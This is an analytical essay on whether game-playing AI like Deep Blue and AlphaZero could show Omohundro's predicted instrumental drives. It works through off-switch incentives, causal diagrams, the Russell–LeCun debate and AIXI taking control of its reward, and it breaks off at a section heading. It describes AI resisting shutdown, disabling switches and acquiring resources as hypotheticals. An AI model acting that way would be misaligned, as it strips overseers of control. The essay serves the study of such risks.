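# Whether closed games with fixed rewards could ever reveal instrumental goal pursuit

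## The predicted chess robot and the game-playing programs that were built

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable AI systems would come to share a few instrumental goals, whatever task they were designed for, with few exceptions. His example was a chess-playing robot. He claimed that unless its builders took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of whom it hurt. Researchers call these shared goals convergent because they would serve a wide range of final goals, which are the goals an agent pursues for their own sake.

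Engineers have built programs that play chess, Go, StarCraft and Dota at or above expert level, and nobody has reported one of them doing what Omohundro described. Some people count this as evidence against his prediction. Others reply that even perfect goal-seekers could not have shown the behavior in a game closed off from the outside world, with a single scoring rule.

### From a chess goal to an off switch

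Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute address he gave in Memphis in March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. He argues that such systems face the same pressures however engineers build them, and lists neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms as examples.

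The next step comes from economics, where a utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann, an agent whose choices are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility is open to losses that bring it nothing in return. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person can drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Rivals in a market or in nature exploit only the mistakes they have already found, but a system that can inspect and rewrite its own code has reason to remove all of its mistakes. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to become a maximizer, an agent that chooses whatever it expects to bring the most of one quantity, in both familiar and new situations.

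If the maximizer is a robot with a chess goal, it plays no more chess once someone switches it off, so it would score almost any action that keeps it running above letting that happen. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, derives the other predictions the same way. If more resources mean better chess, the robot should get more resources, and if copies of it would play more chess, it should make copies. It should also resist any change to its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of an attempt to make the robot play checkers as well, which it would resist because it would then play less chess.

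Finally, designers might try to prevent self-modification by denying the robot access to its machine code or making it averse to changing itself. Omohundro expects a capable system to try to get around either safeguard, and perhaps to build other agents to do the forbidden work.

On his account, nearly any goal leads an agent to protect itself, with a few exceptions such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. But whether an agent alters its score depends on how the designers wrote the goal. The robot presumably has an internal register that counts the games it has won. If the designers define utility as the number in that register, the best plan is to skip chess and increment it. If they define utility as games actually won, inflating the register gains nothing because it is only a record.

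### Five programs

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York in 1997. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Experts had thought play at that level was at least ten years away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random play and only the rules, and within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, defeating a world-champion program in each, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, a game in which players build armies and fight across a map they can only partly see. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five defeated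 the world champions of the team battle game Dota 2 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

Nobody reported that any of the five programs resisted a shutdown, copied itself to another machine or took computing power its operators had not assigned to it.

### Learning from reward

All of these programs except Deep Blue learned at least partly by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. The agent is the system that acts, and the environment is everything it observes and acts on. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves from one state to another. In chess, the state is the board position plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, and the actions are the legal moves. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what happens. An episode is one run from start to finish, here one game. The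 agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward per episode tends to rise.

AlphaZero's reward function is about as simple as one can be. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains, a win counted as plus one, a draw as zero and a loss as minus one. The average reward that a policy earns is therefore

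expected reward = (probability of winning) − (probability of losing).

AlphaZero's reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so a policy that wins 60% of its games, draws 30% and loses 10% averages 0.5 per game. Training pushes that average toward 1. The reward doesn't count electricity or processors, and because it scores each game separately, it gives no credit for playing more games. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, resists being switched off because that would stop it from playing chess in the future.

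These agents trained largely through self-play, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself or an earlier version. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used self-play at IBM in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached expert level with it in the 1990s. Because the opponent is always about equally strong, even a small improvement in strategy changes who wins, and the learner gets useful feedback at once. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that studied no human games, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Self-play also supplies far more practice than a human could get. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 in about ten months, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). All of that practice took place inside the game, so an agent could learn nothing from it about the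 data center.

### Searching ahead, or acting from a network alone

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. Plaat traces the design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, in which a search function generates possible continuations from the current position and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. The classic version, minimax, assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply, works back from the scores at the ends of the lines, and plays the move that leaves the program best off. Go has too many continuations for this to work well. From 2006, Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only a sample of them. AlphaZero combines such a search with a neural network that estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win, so the search concentrates on the better lines.

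Search needs a model of the rules, which takes a position and a move and returns the exact next position. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five chose their actions without one. At each step, a trained network received the information the game made visible and output a command, without explicitly examining possible futures. Any foresight they had was encoded in the network's learned connections.

| Program | Source of its skill | How it chooses | What it can output |
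|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Engineers' evaluation framework, tuned on human games | Search | Chess moves |
| AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | Search guided by networks | Go moves |
| AlphaZero | Self-play only | Search guided by a network | Moves in chess, shogi or Go |
| AlphaStar | Human games, then self-play | Network alone | StarCraft II commands |
| OpenAI Five | Self-play | Network alone | Dota 2 commands |

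A search program compares future positions and picks the line with the best score, so within the game it comes fairly close to the maximizer in Omohundro's argument. But every branch of its tree is a legal move, so it never considers a future in which somebody has unplugged the computer. A network that acts without search may not compare futures at all. Its policy may consist of learned heuristics, habits of action that training rewarded and that persist whether or not they still serve the goal. For example, an agent can learn to retreat when outnumbered, because doing so wins games, without representing victory at all.

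### The inference from silence

Omohundro predicted that strong goal-seeking systems would protect themselves and gather resources. The argument against him is that engineers built systems that pursue victory more skillfully than any human, and none showed these drives, so his prediction is doubtful or at least fails to explain the cases we have.

The argument is stronger because he chose chess himself, precisely because it seems harmless, and held that the type of architecture does not matter. A chess or Go program would plainly benefit from more computing power, since it could search deeper, yet none has ever tried to shut down other processes on its computer to get it. A lack of inventiveness is a poor explanation for this, since AlphaGo found moves that surprised professionals.

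A defender of Omohundro can reply that his prediction concerns agents with general knowledge of the world, and that none of the five programs qualifies. Omohundro spoke eleven years after Deep Blue's victory, and his audience knew that Deep Blue did not guard its off switch, so he can hardly have meant that any program that plays chess well enough will do so. His claim covers "sufficiently powerful" systems, and he assumes some ability to model the future effects of one's actions and to reason about them. Deep Blue could model only the effects of chess moves. The defender's reading is fair, but it leaves the chess robot with little in common with any existing chess program, which makes the example much less alarming.

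*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's prediction because designers define the space of possibilities that a chess algorithm searches. It argues that the algorithm's goal has meaning only within that space, so a chess program that steps outside it to win is "impossible by definition", however much computing power it has. The post accepts that an algorithm whose tactics did extend beyond the game could well find the strategies Omohundro describes, and compares it to a military drone that someone has taught to play chess. Both sides can therefore agree on why Deep Blue never acted outside the game, but they disagree about whether it was ever a test of the prediction.

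### The reply in four premises

The reply to the inference from silence builds an argument on that agreement. The argument has four numbered premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others. If the argument succeeds, the game-playing programs no longer count as evidence against Omohundro, but it adds no evidence for him.

1. The predicted behavior consists of acts on things outside the game. Off switches, processors and other people's computers are part of the world around a chess program, and none of them is a piece or a square. The premise is less comfortable in StarCraft, where gathering resources and keeping one's units alive are ordinary play.

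2. A closed game gives no access to those things. A closed game is one whose permitted actions change only the state of the game, with rules and scoring the player cannot alter. Chess on paper fits the definition perfectly. Chess software runs on a physical machine, and whether a particular program was really sealed in is a question about that machine; skeptics have imagined, for example, a tree search that exhausts the computer's memory until the operating system kills rival programs.

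3. Inside the game, a maximizer and a bundle of learned heuristics look alike. The thought is that a fixed reward, one scoring rule that stays unchanged throughout training and testing, favors the same winning moves from both. An observer who sees only strong play then has no way to tell which kind of agent produced it. This is the most exposed of the four, because it rules out in advance any test that could separate the two by changing the position, the opponent or the goal.

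4. So the absence of the behavior tells us nothing about which was built. "Nothing" is a strong word here. If one of these games did leave a usable way out, and the agent was capable of finding it, then the agent's failure to take it would count for something.

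## What counts as pursuing an instrumental goal

The reply's first premise is that the predicted behavior would occur outside the game and involve things like off switches, processors and other people's computers. Whether that is right depends on what counts as pursuing an instrumental goal. A chess program that captures a queen in order to win has arguably already pursued one within the game.

### Final, instrumental and convergent goals

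An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it serves a further goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and uses it to explain why he finds Omohundro's word "drive" misleading. People with all sorts of aims have reason to file, since it spares them trouble that would interfere with those aims, but hardly anyone feels an urge to do it.

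Bostrom calls his version of Omohundro's claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This inference from usefulness to behavior depends on the agent's ability to recognize what is useful. More processors would help a chess program win, but the program cannot recognize this, so the thesis gives no reason to expect it to try to get them.

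For self-preservation, Bostrom also assumes that the agent's final goal extends some way into the future, so that the agent can help achieve it by surviving. Such an agent would protect its final goals, as Omohundro's robot does, but it has no such reason to protect its subgoals, which Bostrom expects it to revise routinely as it learns more.

### A test for means

The definition of an instrumental goal depends on the word "because", and an observer can't see an agent's reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) replaces the word with a question about what the agent would otherwise have done. In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water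 them, so she intended them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him regardless, so he intended the payout and not the loss of the car.

Under the test, an agent can intend the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. It intends all three, because it could skip any step whose result was certain without its effort. Resisting shutdown is therefore an instrumental goal in the same sense as getting the beans.

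The full definition compares the policy the agent follows with an alternative it could have followed. Take a set of outcomes and hold them at the values they would have under the agent's actual policy. The agent intends those outcomes if, for some alternative,

expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcomes held fixed,

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. Utility is whatever quantity the agent maximizes, which for a game-playing program we can take to be its reward. The requirement of a smallest set keeps out side effects. The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons that only suffice together. Alice might donate to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes, and keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits.

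This definition applies to the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it has no influence over. For the agent to intend an outcome, its model must contain a causal path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. A chess program's model contains no off switch, so the program can't intend to protect one, however well it plays.

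Because an AI system's model is hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioral version, in which an observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent's policy changes. The two versions agree for an ideal agent, which adopts the best policy under every such change and switches only when it gains by switching. The behavioral version needs care with other systems. The researchers gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the goal of making a user say "banana" and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user toward "monkey" first and then toward "banana" once the user had said "monkey", as expected if "monkey" was a means.

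In another trial, however, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 aware of what it was translating, or shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and harmless. The test works only if the observer changes the outcome without changing anything else that matters to the agent.

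### A queen won and returned

Suppose a chess program captures its opponent's queen, for an expected reward of 0.8, instead of playing a quiet move worth 0.5. Suppose also that we could guarantee the queen would disappear after the quiet move. If that would raise the quiet move's value to 0.8 or more, the program made the capture in order to win the queen. The capture also leaves the program's knight on the edge of the board. Guaranteeing that the knight would end up there after the quiet move would not raise that move's value, so the knight's position is a side effect.

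A few moves later, the opponent's remaining pieces close in on the program's king. If the program keeps its queen, its expected reward is 0.6. If it trades the queen for the rook and bishop leading the attack, it reaches a simple endgame worth 0.95. It makes the trade. Suppose that keeping the queen would have been worth at least 0.95 if the attack were certain to end anyway. Then the program made the trade to end the attack, and losing the queen was only a side effect.

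A program that valued queens for their own sake would have kept the one it won. Winning a queen and then giving back the advantage is consistent with a fixed final goal, because an agent with such a goal should drop a subgoal once it stops being useful.

The example shows a subgoal that serves one win, not a drive useful for many goals, which is what Bostrom means by convergence. An extra queen helps with several chess goals, such as winning quickly or avoiding defeat, and researchers have based a formal measure of power on this kind of general usefulness. But in losing chess, where players try to get rid of all their pieces, capturing the queen helps the opponent. If a program has only ever had one goal, an observer can't directly see whether it would seek the same things in pursuit of a different one.

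Games might also show pursuit that stays coherent when the situation changes. A program that wins from a position new to it is doing more than repeating a memorized sequence. Changing the rules or trying to unplug the computer mid-game would be a harder test. People who disagree about whether chess programs have goals mostly disagree about how large a change the program must be able to handle.

### Whether chess programs want to win

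In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, counts a system as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves reliably steers the board toward checkmate, which Soares considers a type of wanting.

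Soares's other example is a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program does poorly by this standard, because it overcomes any obstacle that takes the form of a chess move but does nothing about a missing power supply. Soares can accept this because he treats wanting as a matter of degree. But a commenter on his post posed a dilemma. If a chess program wants to win, then we can infer little about how a system will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something in this sense, and if the program doesn't want to win, then long-term planning is possible without wanting.

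MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views for a general audience, uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behavior, which it defines as persistently changing the world in ways that "yield a specific long-term outcome". According to *The Problem*, no opponent can make Stockfish go easy on them, and if an opponent blocks its plan, it immediately finds another. Both observations are correct for moves on the board. Calling some of its moves "brilliant feints" is more doubtful, because a feint relies on fooling the opponent, whereas a program that assumes its opponent will make the best replies chooses moves that work even if the opponent sees through them.

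An article from the Future of Life Institute argues that people watching a modern chess program can no longer explain its moves by saying that it likes to move its queen or misunderstands the center. They can explain a move only by saying that it leads to a future win. This is a good reason to describe the program as pursuing victory when predicting its next move, but it doesn't show what the program would do if someone offered it a second computer.

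The post *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that a trained chess program receives no reward for winning, doesn't react when its opponent makes an illegal move, doesn't bait weak players into mistakes and doesn't look for more games to win. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only options are valid chess moves, but few of them would still look that way in the real world. Training doesn't favor any particular way of extending these functions beyond chess, so the author sees no reason to expect a program to carry the goal of winning beyond the board.

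The argument about extensions is strong. The examples are weaker, and they fail for different reasons. Deep Blue's search aimed at winning positions although nobody had trained it by reward, so receiving a reward during play can't be what makes something a goal. The author also claims that a chess program doesn't know that the positions it sees belong to the same game, but some comparable programs receive a little history. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) describes a Go program whose network takes the last four positions as input. AlphaZero's reward scores each game separately, so even a perfect maximizer of that reward would have no reason to seek another opponent for more games.

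The point about baiting weak players has better support. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forces a draw by pushing a pawn. A grandmaster who saw its calculations objected that no human would play the move, because other moves carried no risk and left White chances to go wrong. AlphaZero treats all moves that lead to a draw as equal, even if one of them demands much more precise play from the opponent. An agent trying to beat its actual opponent would have kept the game going. AlphaZero comes closer to pursuing the best result against an opponent as strong as itself, which is still a goal, though a narrower one than "winning" suggests.

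A Human Progress essay about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, grants that a chess program has a goal in a loose sense, but calls that goal myopic and "boxed into one particular game", perhaps even into one move. The essay correctly observes that no engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate, even though this would prevent it from winning. That is evidence against any claim that chess programs pursue victory by every physical means. Chess programs do ignore the world beyond the board, but "myopic" is misleading about how they play, since a program can give up a queen now for a win thirty moves later.

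In a reply to the post, a MIRI employee who worked on *The Problem* wrote that chess programs are safe because they can do so little, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". Someone could list every output in advance and check that none is dangerous. The employee added that Stockfish was only meant to show that AI can outdo humans at a cognitive task and pursue a goal over many moves. The post's author answered that a narrow training environment matters more than a short list of outputs. A language model trained to play chess could write anything, but the author still wouldn't expect a desire to win to appear outside the game.

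The post and MIRI predict the same behavior from Stockfish but use "goal" differently. The post defines a goal as a simple description that predicts what a system does in general, and "trying to win" no longer predicts what Stockfish does once its options include anything beyond chess moves. MIRI accepts a description that works inside the game. MIRI's narrower usage is better for describing play, because it explains both why Stockfish captures the queen and why it gives the queen back. But it doesn't justify inferring that Stockfish would protect its off switch if it had the chance.

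### The exchange over AlphaZero's reward

Even if AlphaZero pursues something, it might not be pursuing its reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that seek reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it throws away trash, the training strengthens habits of recognizing and picking up trash. The robot may later learn what the button does and still not want to press it.

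One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want it. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce creatures that aim to do so. In a note added in September 2023, he specified that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and, unlike AlphaZero, have no model for looking ahead.

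The writer Gwern Branwen mocked the idea that AlphaZero and other planning systems are awkward exceptions one can safely ignore. Turner replied that he didn't regard AlphaZero as an exception. He would agree that a system optimizes reward if most of its power came from searching directly over rewards. Much of AlphaZero's power comes from a learned evaluator, and the combined system might be optimizing something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger".

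The dispute depends on how AlphaZero's search uses its network's estimates. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero (2020)* explains that the search plays out possible continuations to a certain depth, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and passes those estimates back up the tree to update its estimate of the first move's value.

Branwen answered that enough search removes the evaluator's influence. A search tree that keeps growing eventually reaches the end of every line, where the rules determine the result and the network's errors no longer matter. He compared the network to a cache, a store of earlier results that makes a calculation faster without changing what it calculates. A program that tends to capture pieces would stop as soon as the search found that a capture loses.

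Branwen is right about unlimited search, but no program comes close to that from the opening position. Early in a game, the lines AlphaZero examines stop far short of checkmate, so its choice depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator overrates bishops, the program will too, until it searches deeply enough to correct the error. Near the end of a game, the search often reaches finished positions, and Branwen's description fits well. The evaluator's preferences are also tied to winning, because training pushes it to predict the result. In the paper that introduced AlphaGo, Silver (2016) describes the reinforcement learning stage as adjusting the policy toward "the correct goal of winning games" instead of predicting human moves accurately.

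Turner's definition can't be applied inside the game. It depends on what an agent does when it can get reward without completing the task, and in sealed chess the program gets a reward of 1 exactly when it wins. Its play can still show whether it is pursuing a win or things that usually accompany one, like pieces and territory.

### Winning by half a point

Go offers the clearest evidence, because a game of Go ends with a score but AlphaGo's reward recorded only who won. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) note in *Leela Zero Score* that AlphaGo and its descendants make inferior moves late in the game that give away points. Such a program gets the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by thirty.

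Morandin and colleagues model the reason with an S-shaped curve:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead)),

where the lead is the expected difference in points and β measures how certain that estimate is. Set β to 1. A program that lets a lead of ten points shrink to eight sees its chance of winning fall by about 0.03 percentage points. If the same two points take it from one ahead to one behind, its chance falls from 73% to 27%. Points are worth fighting for when the game is close and almost worthless once it is decided.

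Under the test of Ward and colleagues, territory is therefore an instrumental goal for part of the game. In a close position, guaranteeing two extra points after some other move could make that move as good as the one the program chose, so the program plays for points. Once victory is nearly certain, the guarantee changes almost nothing, and the program stops playing for them. If it pursued territory for its own sake, it would still play for points then.

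A program rewarded for points rather than wins plays very differently. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go (2018)* explains the danger of averaging scores in the search. Suppose one move wins by one point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by one, for an average of 0.8 points. Another wins by forty points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by ten, for an average of 5. A program that maximizes its average score picks the second move, even though that move loses 70% of the time.

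Pasqualini and colleagues built such a program for a small nine-by-nine board, starting from Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero. It played 1.4 million practice games before it stopped improving. It then lost fourteen of fifteen games to a strong amateur, including several in which it had a clear advantage. It seemed unwilling to sacrifice a few stones for a better result, and in balanced positions it repeatedly overreached for a bigger win when a narrow one was available. Against versions of SAI, it won 48% of its games when the opponent's rating was about 3000 and 15.5% when it was about 3500. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also had to change how the program decides when to stop playing, but the difference in style is what one would expect from the two rewards.

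These programs have as little reason to win quickly as to win by a large margin. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes an example from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one position, AlphaZero could win immediately but favors a move that wins a turn later. It rates its chances of winning above 0.99 after every available move, so it has almost no basis for preferring the faster win.

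This indifference is compatible with maximizing, since a perfect maximizer can choose freely among moves that are equally sure to win. But the programs are not perfect, and *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) reports that their slack moves occasionally lose enough of an advantage to change the result. A perfect maximizer of the probability of winning would never let that happen, even if it ignored the score. The evidence therefore favors Branwen's view over the suggestion that AlphaZero might be pursuing pieces or territory. It leaves open whether the program optimizes reward or winning, which Turner had named as one possible alternative to reward.

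### Which acts the first premise covers

If the predicted behavior is simply the pursuit of means to an end, then the first premise, that game-playing programs have never shown instrumental goals, is false. Chess programs constantly pursue queens and Go programs constantly pursue territory, and both give these up when they stop helping.

The premise is also false if the prediction covers anything useful for a wide range of goals. Bostrom's thesis refers to a wide range of situations and doesn't exclude those inside a game, so minerals in StarCraft or mobility in chess could qualify if they served enough different goals. Coherent pursuit under change can be tested only partly inside a game. An observer can give a program unfamiliar positions on the board, but has to look outside the game to find out how it responds to the prospect of being unplugged.

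Nobody has seen a chess program act to keep its machine running, copy itself or take resources from other people, which are the acts Omohundro listed for his robot. The premise is true of those acts, and the reply should be read as a claim about them. Chess programs' skill at pursuing subgoals on the board is then no longer in dispute, and the remaining question is why that skill never extended to the machines they run on.

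## Why a sealed game gives no reason to act outside it

The reply's second premise is that a closed game gives the player no access to off switches, processors or other people's computers. The best argument for it concerns incentives. If no move can affect the power supply, then even a perfect maximizer has no reason to choose one move over another to protect the power supply, however much reward it would lose in a power cut. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto have developed a way to check such claims using a diagram of causes and effects.

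### Paths from a move to a reward

The drawing is a causal influence diagram. One node represents the agent's decision, another its utility (here, the reward), and the rest represent facts about the world that can vary. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Now imagine that some variable X takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else follows from the decision the agent really made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

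expected reward with X as it would be under the other decision ≠ expected reward as things stand.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if it contains a path from the decision through X to the reward, which Ward and colleagues also require for intention. Without a path from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and without a path from X to the reward, changing X doesn't change the reward, so there is no incentive in either case. When the full path exists, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers.

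For a chess program, the diagram starts with the current position, which the program uses to pick a move. The move affects the next position, which affects the opponent's reply, the program's later moves, the result and finally the reward. The opponent's queen is on this path, so the program can have a reason to capture it. Arrows also run from the processors and the power supply toward the result, because faster processors would improve the program's later moves and a power cut would end the game. But no arrow runs from a move to the processors or the power supply.

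More processors would help, so they have what Everitt and colleagues call value of control. A variable has value of control if the agent would gain from being able to set it, whether or not it can. For example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks would gain from choosing the opinions its users arrive with, but it has no influence over those. It does influence the opinions they hold after reading the posts, so it can have an incentive to manipulate them. An earlier paper on the same diagrams, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), explains why the two ideas are kept separate: incentives should help predict what an agent does, so an incentive to control something should apply only where the agent can influence it. A Go program would gain from a bigger computer, but that gives it no reason to choose one move over another.

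This result already assumes optimal play, so a more skilled program wouldn't change it, which makes it useful to the reply. The assumption is also a limitation, because real programs aren't optimal, and a badly trained one might do something it has no incentive to do.

### An off switch on the board

Suppose an operator watches the game and has a switch that makes the machine resign in the program's place. There is a 10% chance that the operator will press it at the program's next turn. Suppose also that an engineer has wired one square of the board so that moving a rook there disables the switch. The best ordinary move is worth 0.8 if nobody interferes. The rook move is slightly weaker chess, worth 0.7. A resignation counts as a loss, so the expected rewards are

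ordinary move: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62

rook move: 0.70.

A maximizer that knows about the wiring plays the rook move. To apply the definition, we suppose that it plays the rook move but the switch still works, as it would after the ordinary move. The expected reward then falls from 0.70 to 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53, so the program has an incentive to control the switch. The engineer only added an arrow from the moves to the switch and left the reward function unchanged.

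The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in an online argument with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. The post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human has a small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan includes pressing the button. Zador asked why this was optimal, since people might retaliate. Russell answered that it is optimal in the problem as he defined it.

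The chess example shows why they could both be right. The rook move lowers playing strength by 0.1, so it is worth making only if the chance of a forced resignation is above about 5.6%. Pressing Russell's button has no drawback, so it is worth doing if there is any chance above zero that it helps. Zador was in effect adding a drawback. LeCun objected that designers would add safeguards to the objective, and that the robot would have no further reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. Neither objection contradicts the claim that the incentive exists in Russell's problem.

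How the operators score an interrupted game matters as much as the wiring. If they discard such games instead of counting them as losses, pressing the switch no longer affects the reward. The rook can still disable the switch, but the program gains nothing by doing so, and the ordinary move is best again.

### Why a program might leave the switch alone

A program that never interferes with its off switch may be in a setting where interfering cannot affect its reward. This is true of chess on paper, and of the wired board when the operators throw out interrupted games.

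There may also be a route that none of the program's actions can use. The computer that runs a chess program may have a network connection, and a message sent over it might reach whatever controls the power. But the program outputs only moves, and no move sends a message. In a diagram that starts from the program's decision, the path is missing in this case too. The difference matters to anyone who plans to change the system, because adding one command, such as one for sending email, could complete the path.

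The program may also have a suitable action but not know the action's effect. On the wired board, a program unaware of the wiring plays the ordinary move even though it has an incentive to play the rook move. In that case the game isn't sealed, and the program doesn't act outside it because it doesn't know that it can.

How long a program fails to account for the switch depends on how it chooses its moves. Deep Blue's engineers gave it its list of moves and its model of their effects. It could consider the rook move, but its model would predict only a slightly worse position, and it could play a million games on the wired board without learning anything about the switch. A network trained by reward needs no model. If it happens to try the rook move often enough in training, it will lose fewer games to forced resignations, and training will strengthen the habit even if the network doesn't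 represent the switch. AlphaZero's search applies the exact rules of chess and would miss the effect, but its network learns from game results, so it could come to rate positions with a disabled switch more highly.

Even a thoroughly explored switch may not attract a trained agent. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies environments where something, such as a supervisor, can change the action a policy chose before it is carried out. Some training methods compare whole policies by the total reward they earn. On the wired board, such a method compares totals of 0.62 and 0.70 and selects the rook move.

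Q-learning, a common alternative, estimates the value of each action from the rule

value of an action = immediate reward + value of the best action in the next state,

averaged over the states that might come next and usually reduced a little for delay. The "best action" is the best one the program could choose, as if nobody would ever override it. Q-learning therefore rates the ordinary move at 0.8 and the rook move at 0.7, and plays the ordinary move. Langlois and Everitt prove that an agent satisfying this rule learns the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. A related method, Sarsa, can learn from the action that was really carried out next, and then it does respond to them. Q-learning's indifference has a cost, since an agent trained this way also fails to avoid damaging itself.

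The second premise covers only cases in which the program has no path to use. It does not explain cases in which an agent leaves a usable switch alone out of ignorance or because its learning rule disregards interference.

### Goals that apply only to the board

The Utrecht project Responsible Intelligent Systems argues in a blog post that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space, and it extends this argument to every AI system so far. It describes hand-written rules, neural networks and evolutionary methods as different ways of finding strategies within a space the designers chose, and says that none of them enlarges that space. In its view, only the designers have goals, strictly speaking, though it accepts talk of a program's goals as shorthand. One objection is that someone could give a program a wider space. The project replies that this begs the question, because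 it assumes a different program.

This describes Deep Blue well. Its evaluation function scores chess positions and has no score for a locked server room. But a program's space isn't necessarily narrow just because designers define it.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a counterexample. Hutter defined it to consider every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, so he didn't have to add any of them individually. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that one of these hypotheses is that AIXI's reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If that is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. If AIXI also has some way to take over the world and control its own reward, it will find that way and use it.

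The blog post expresses doubt that anyone could manage a completely general search space, and AIXI partly confirms this, since no computer can run it. A search space can still be much broader than a chessboard without including every computable world. The post's argument works for programs whose designers wrote the model by hand, but a program that learns its model from experience may discover things its designers never thought to include.

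### Desires that stay on the board

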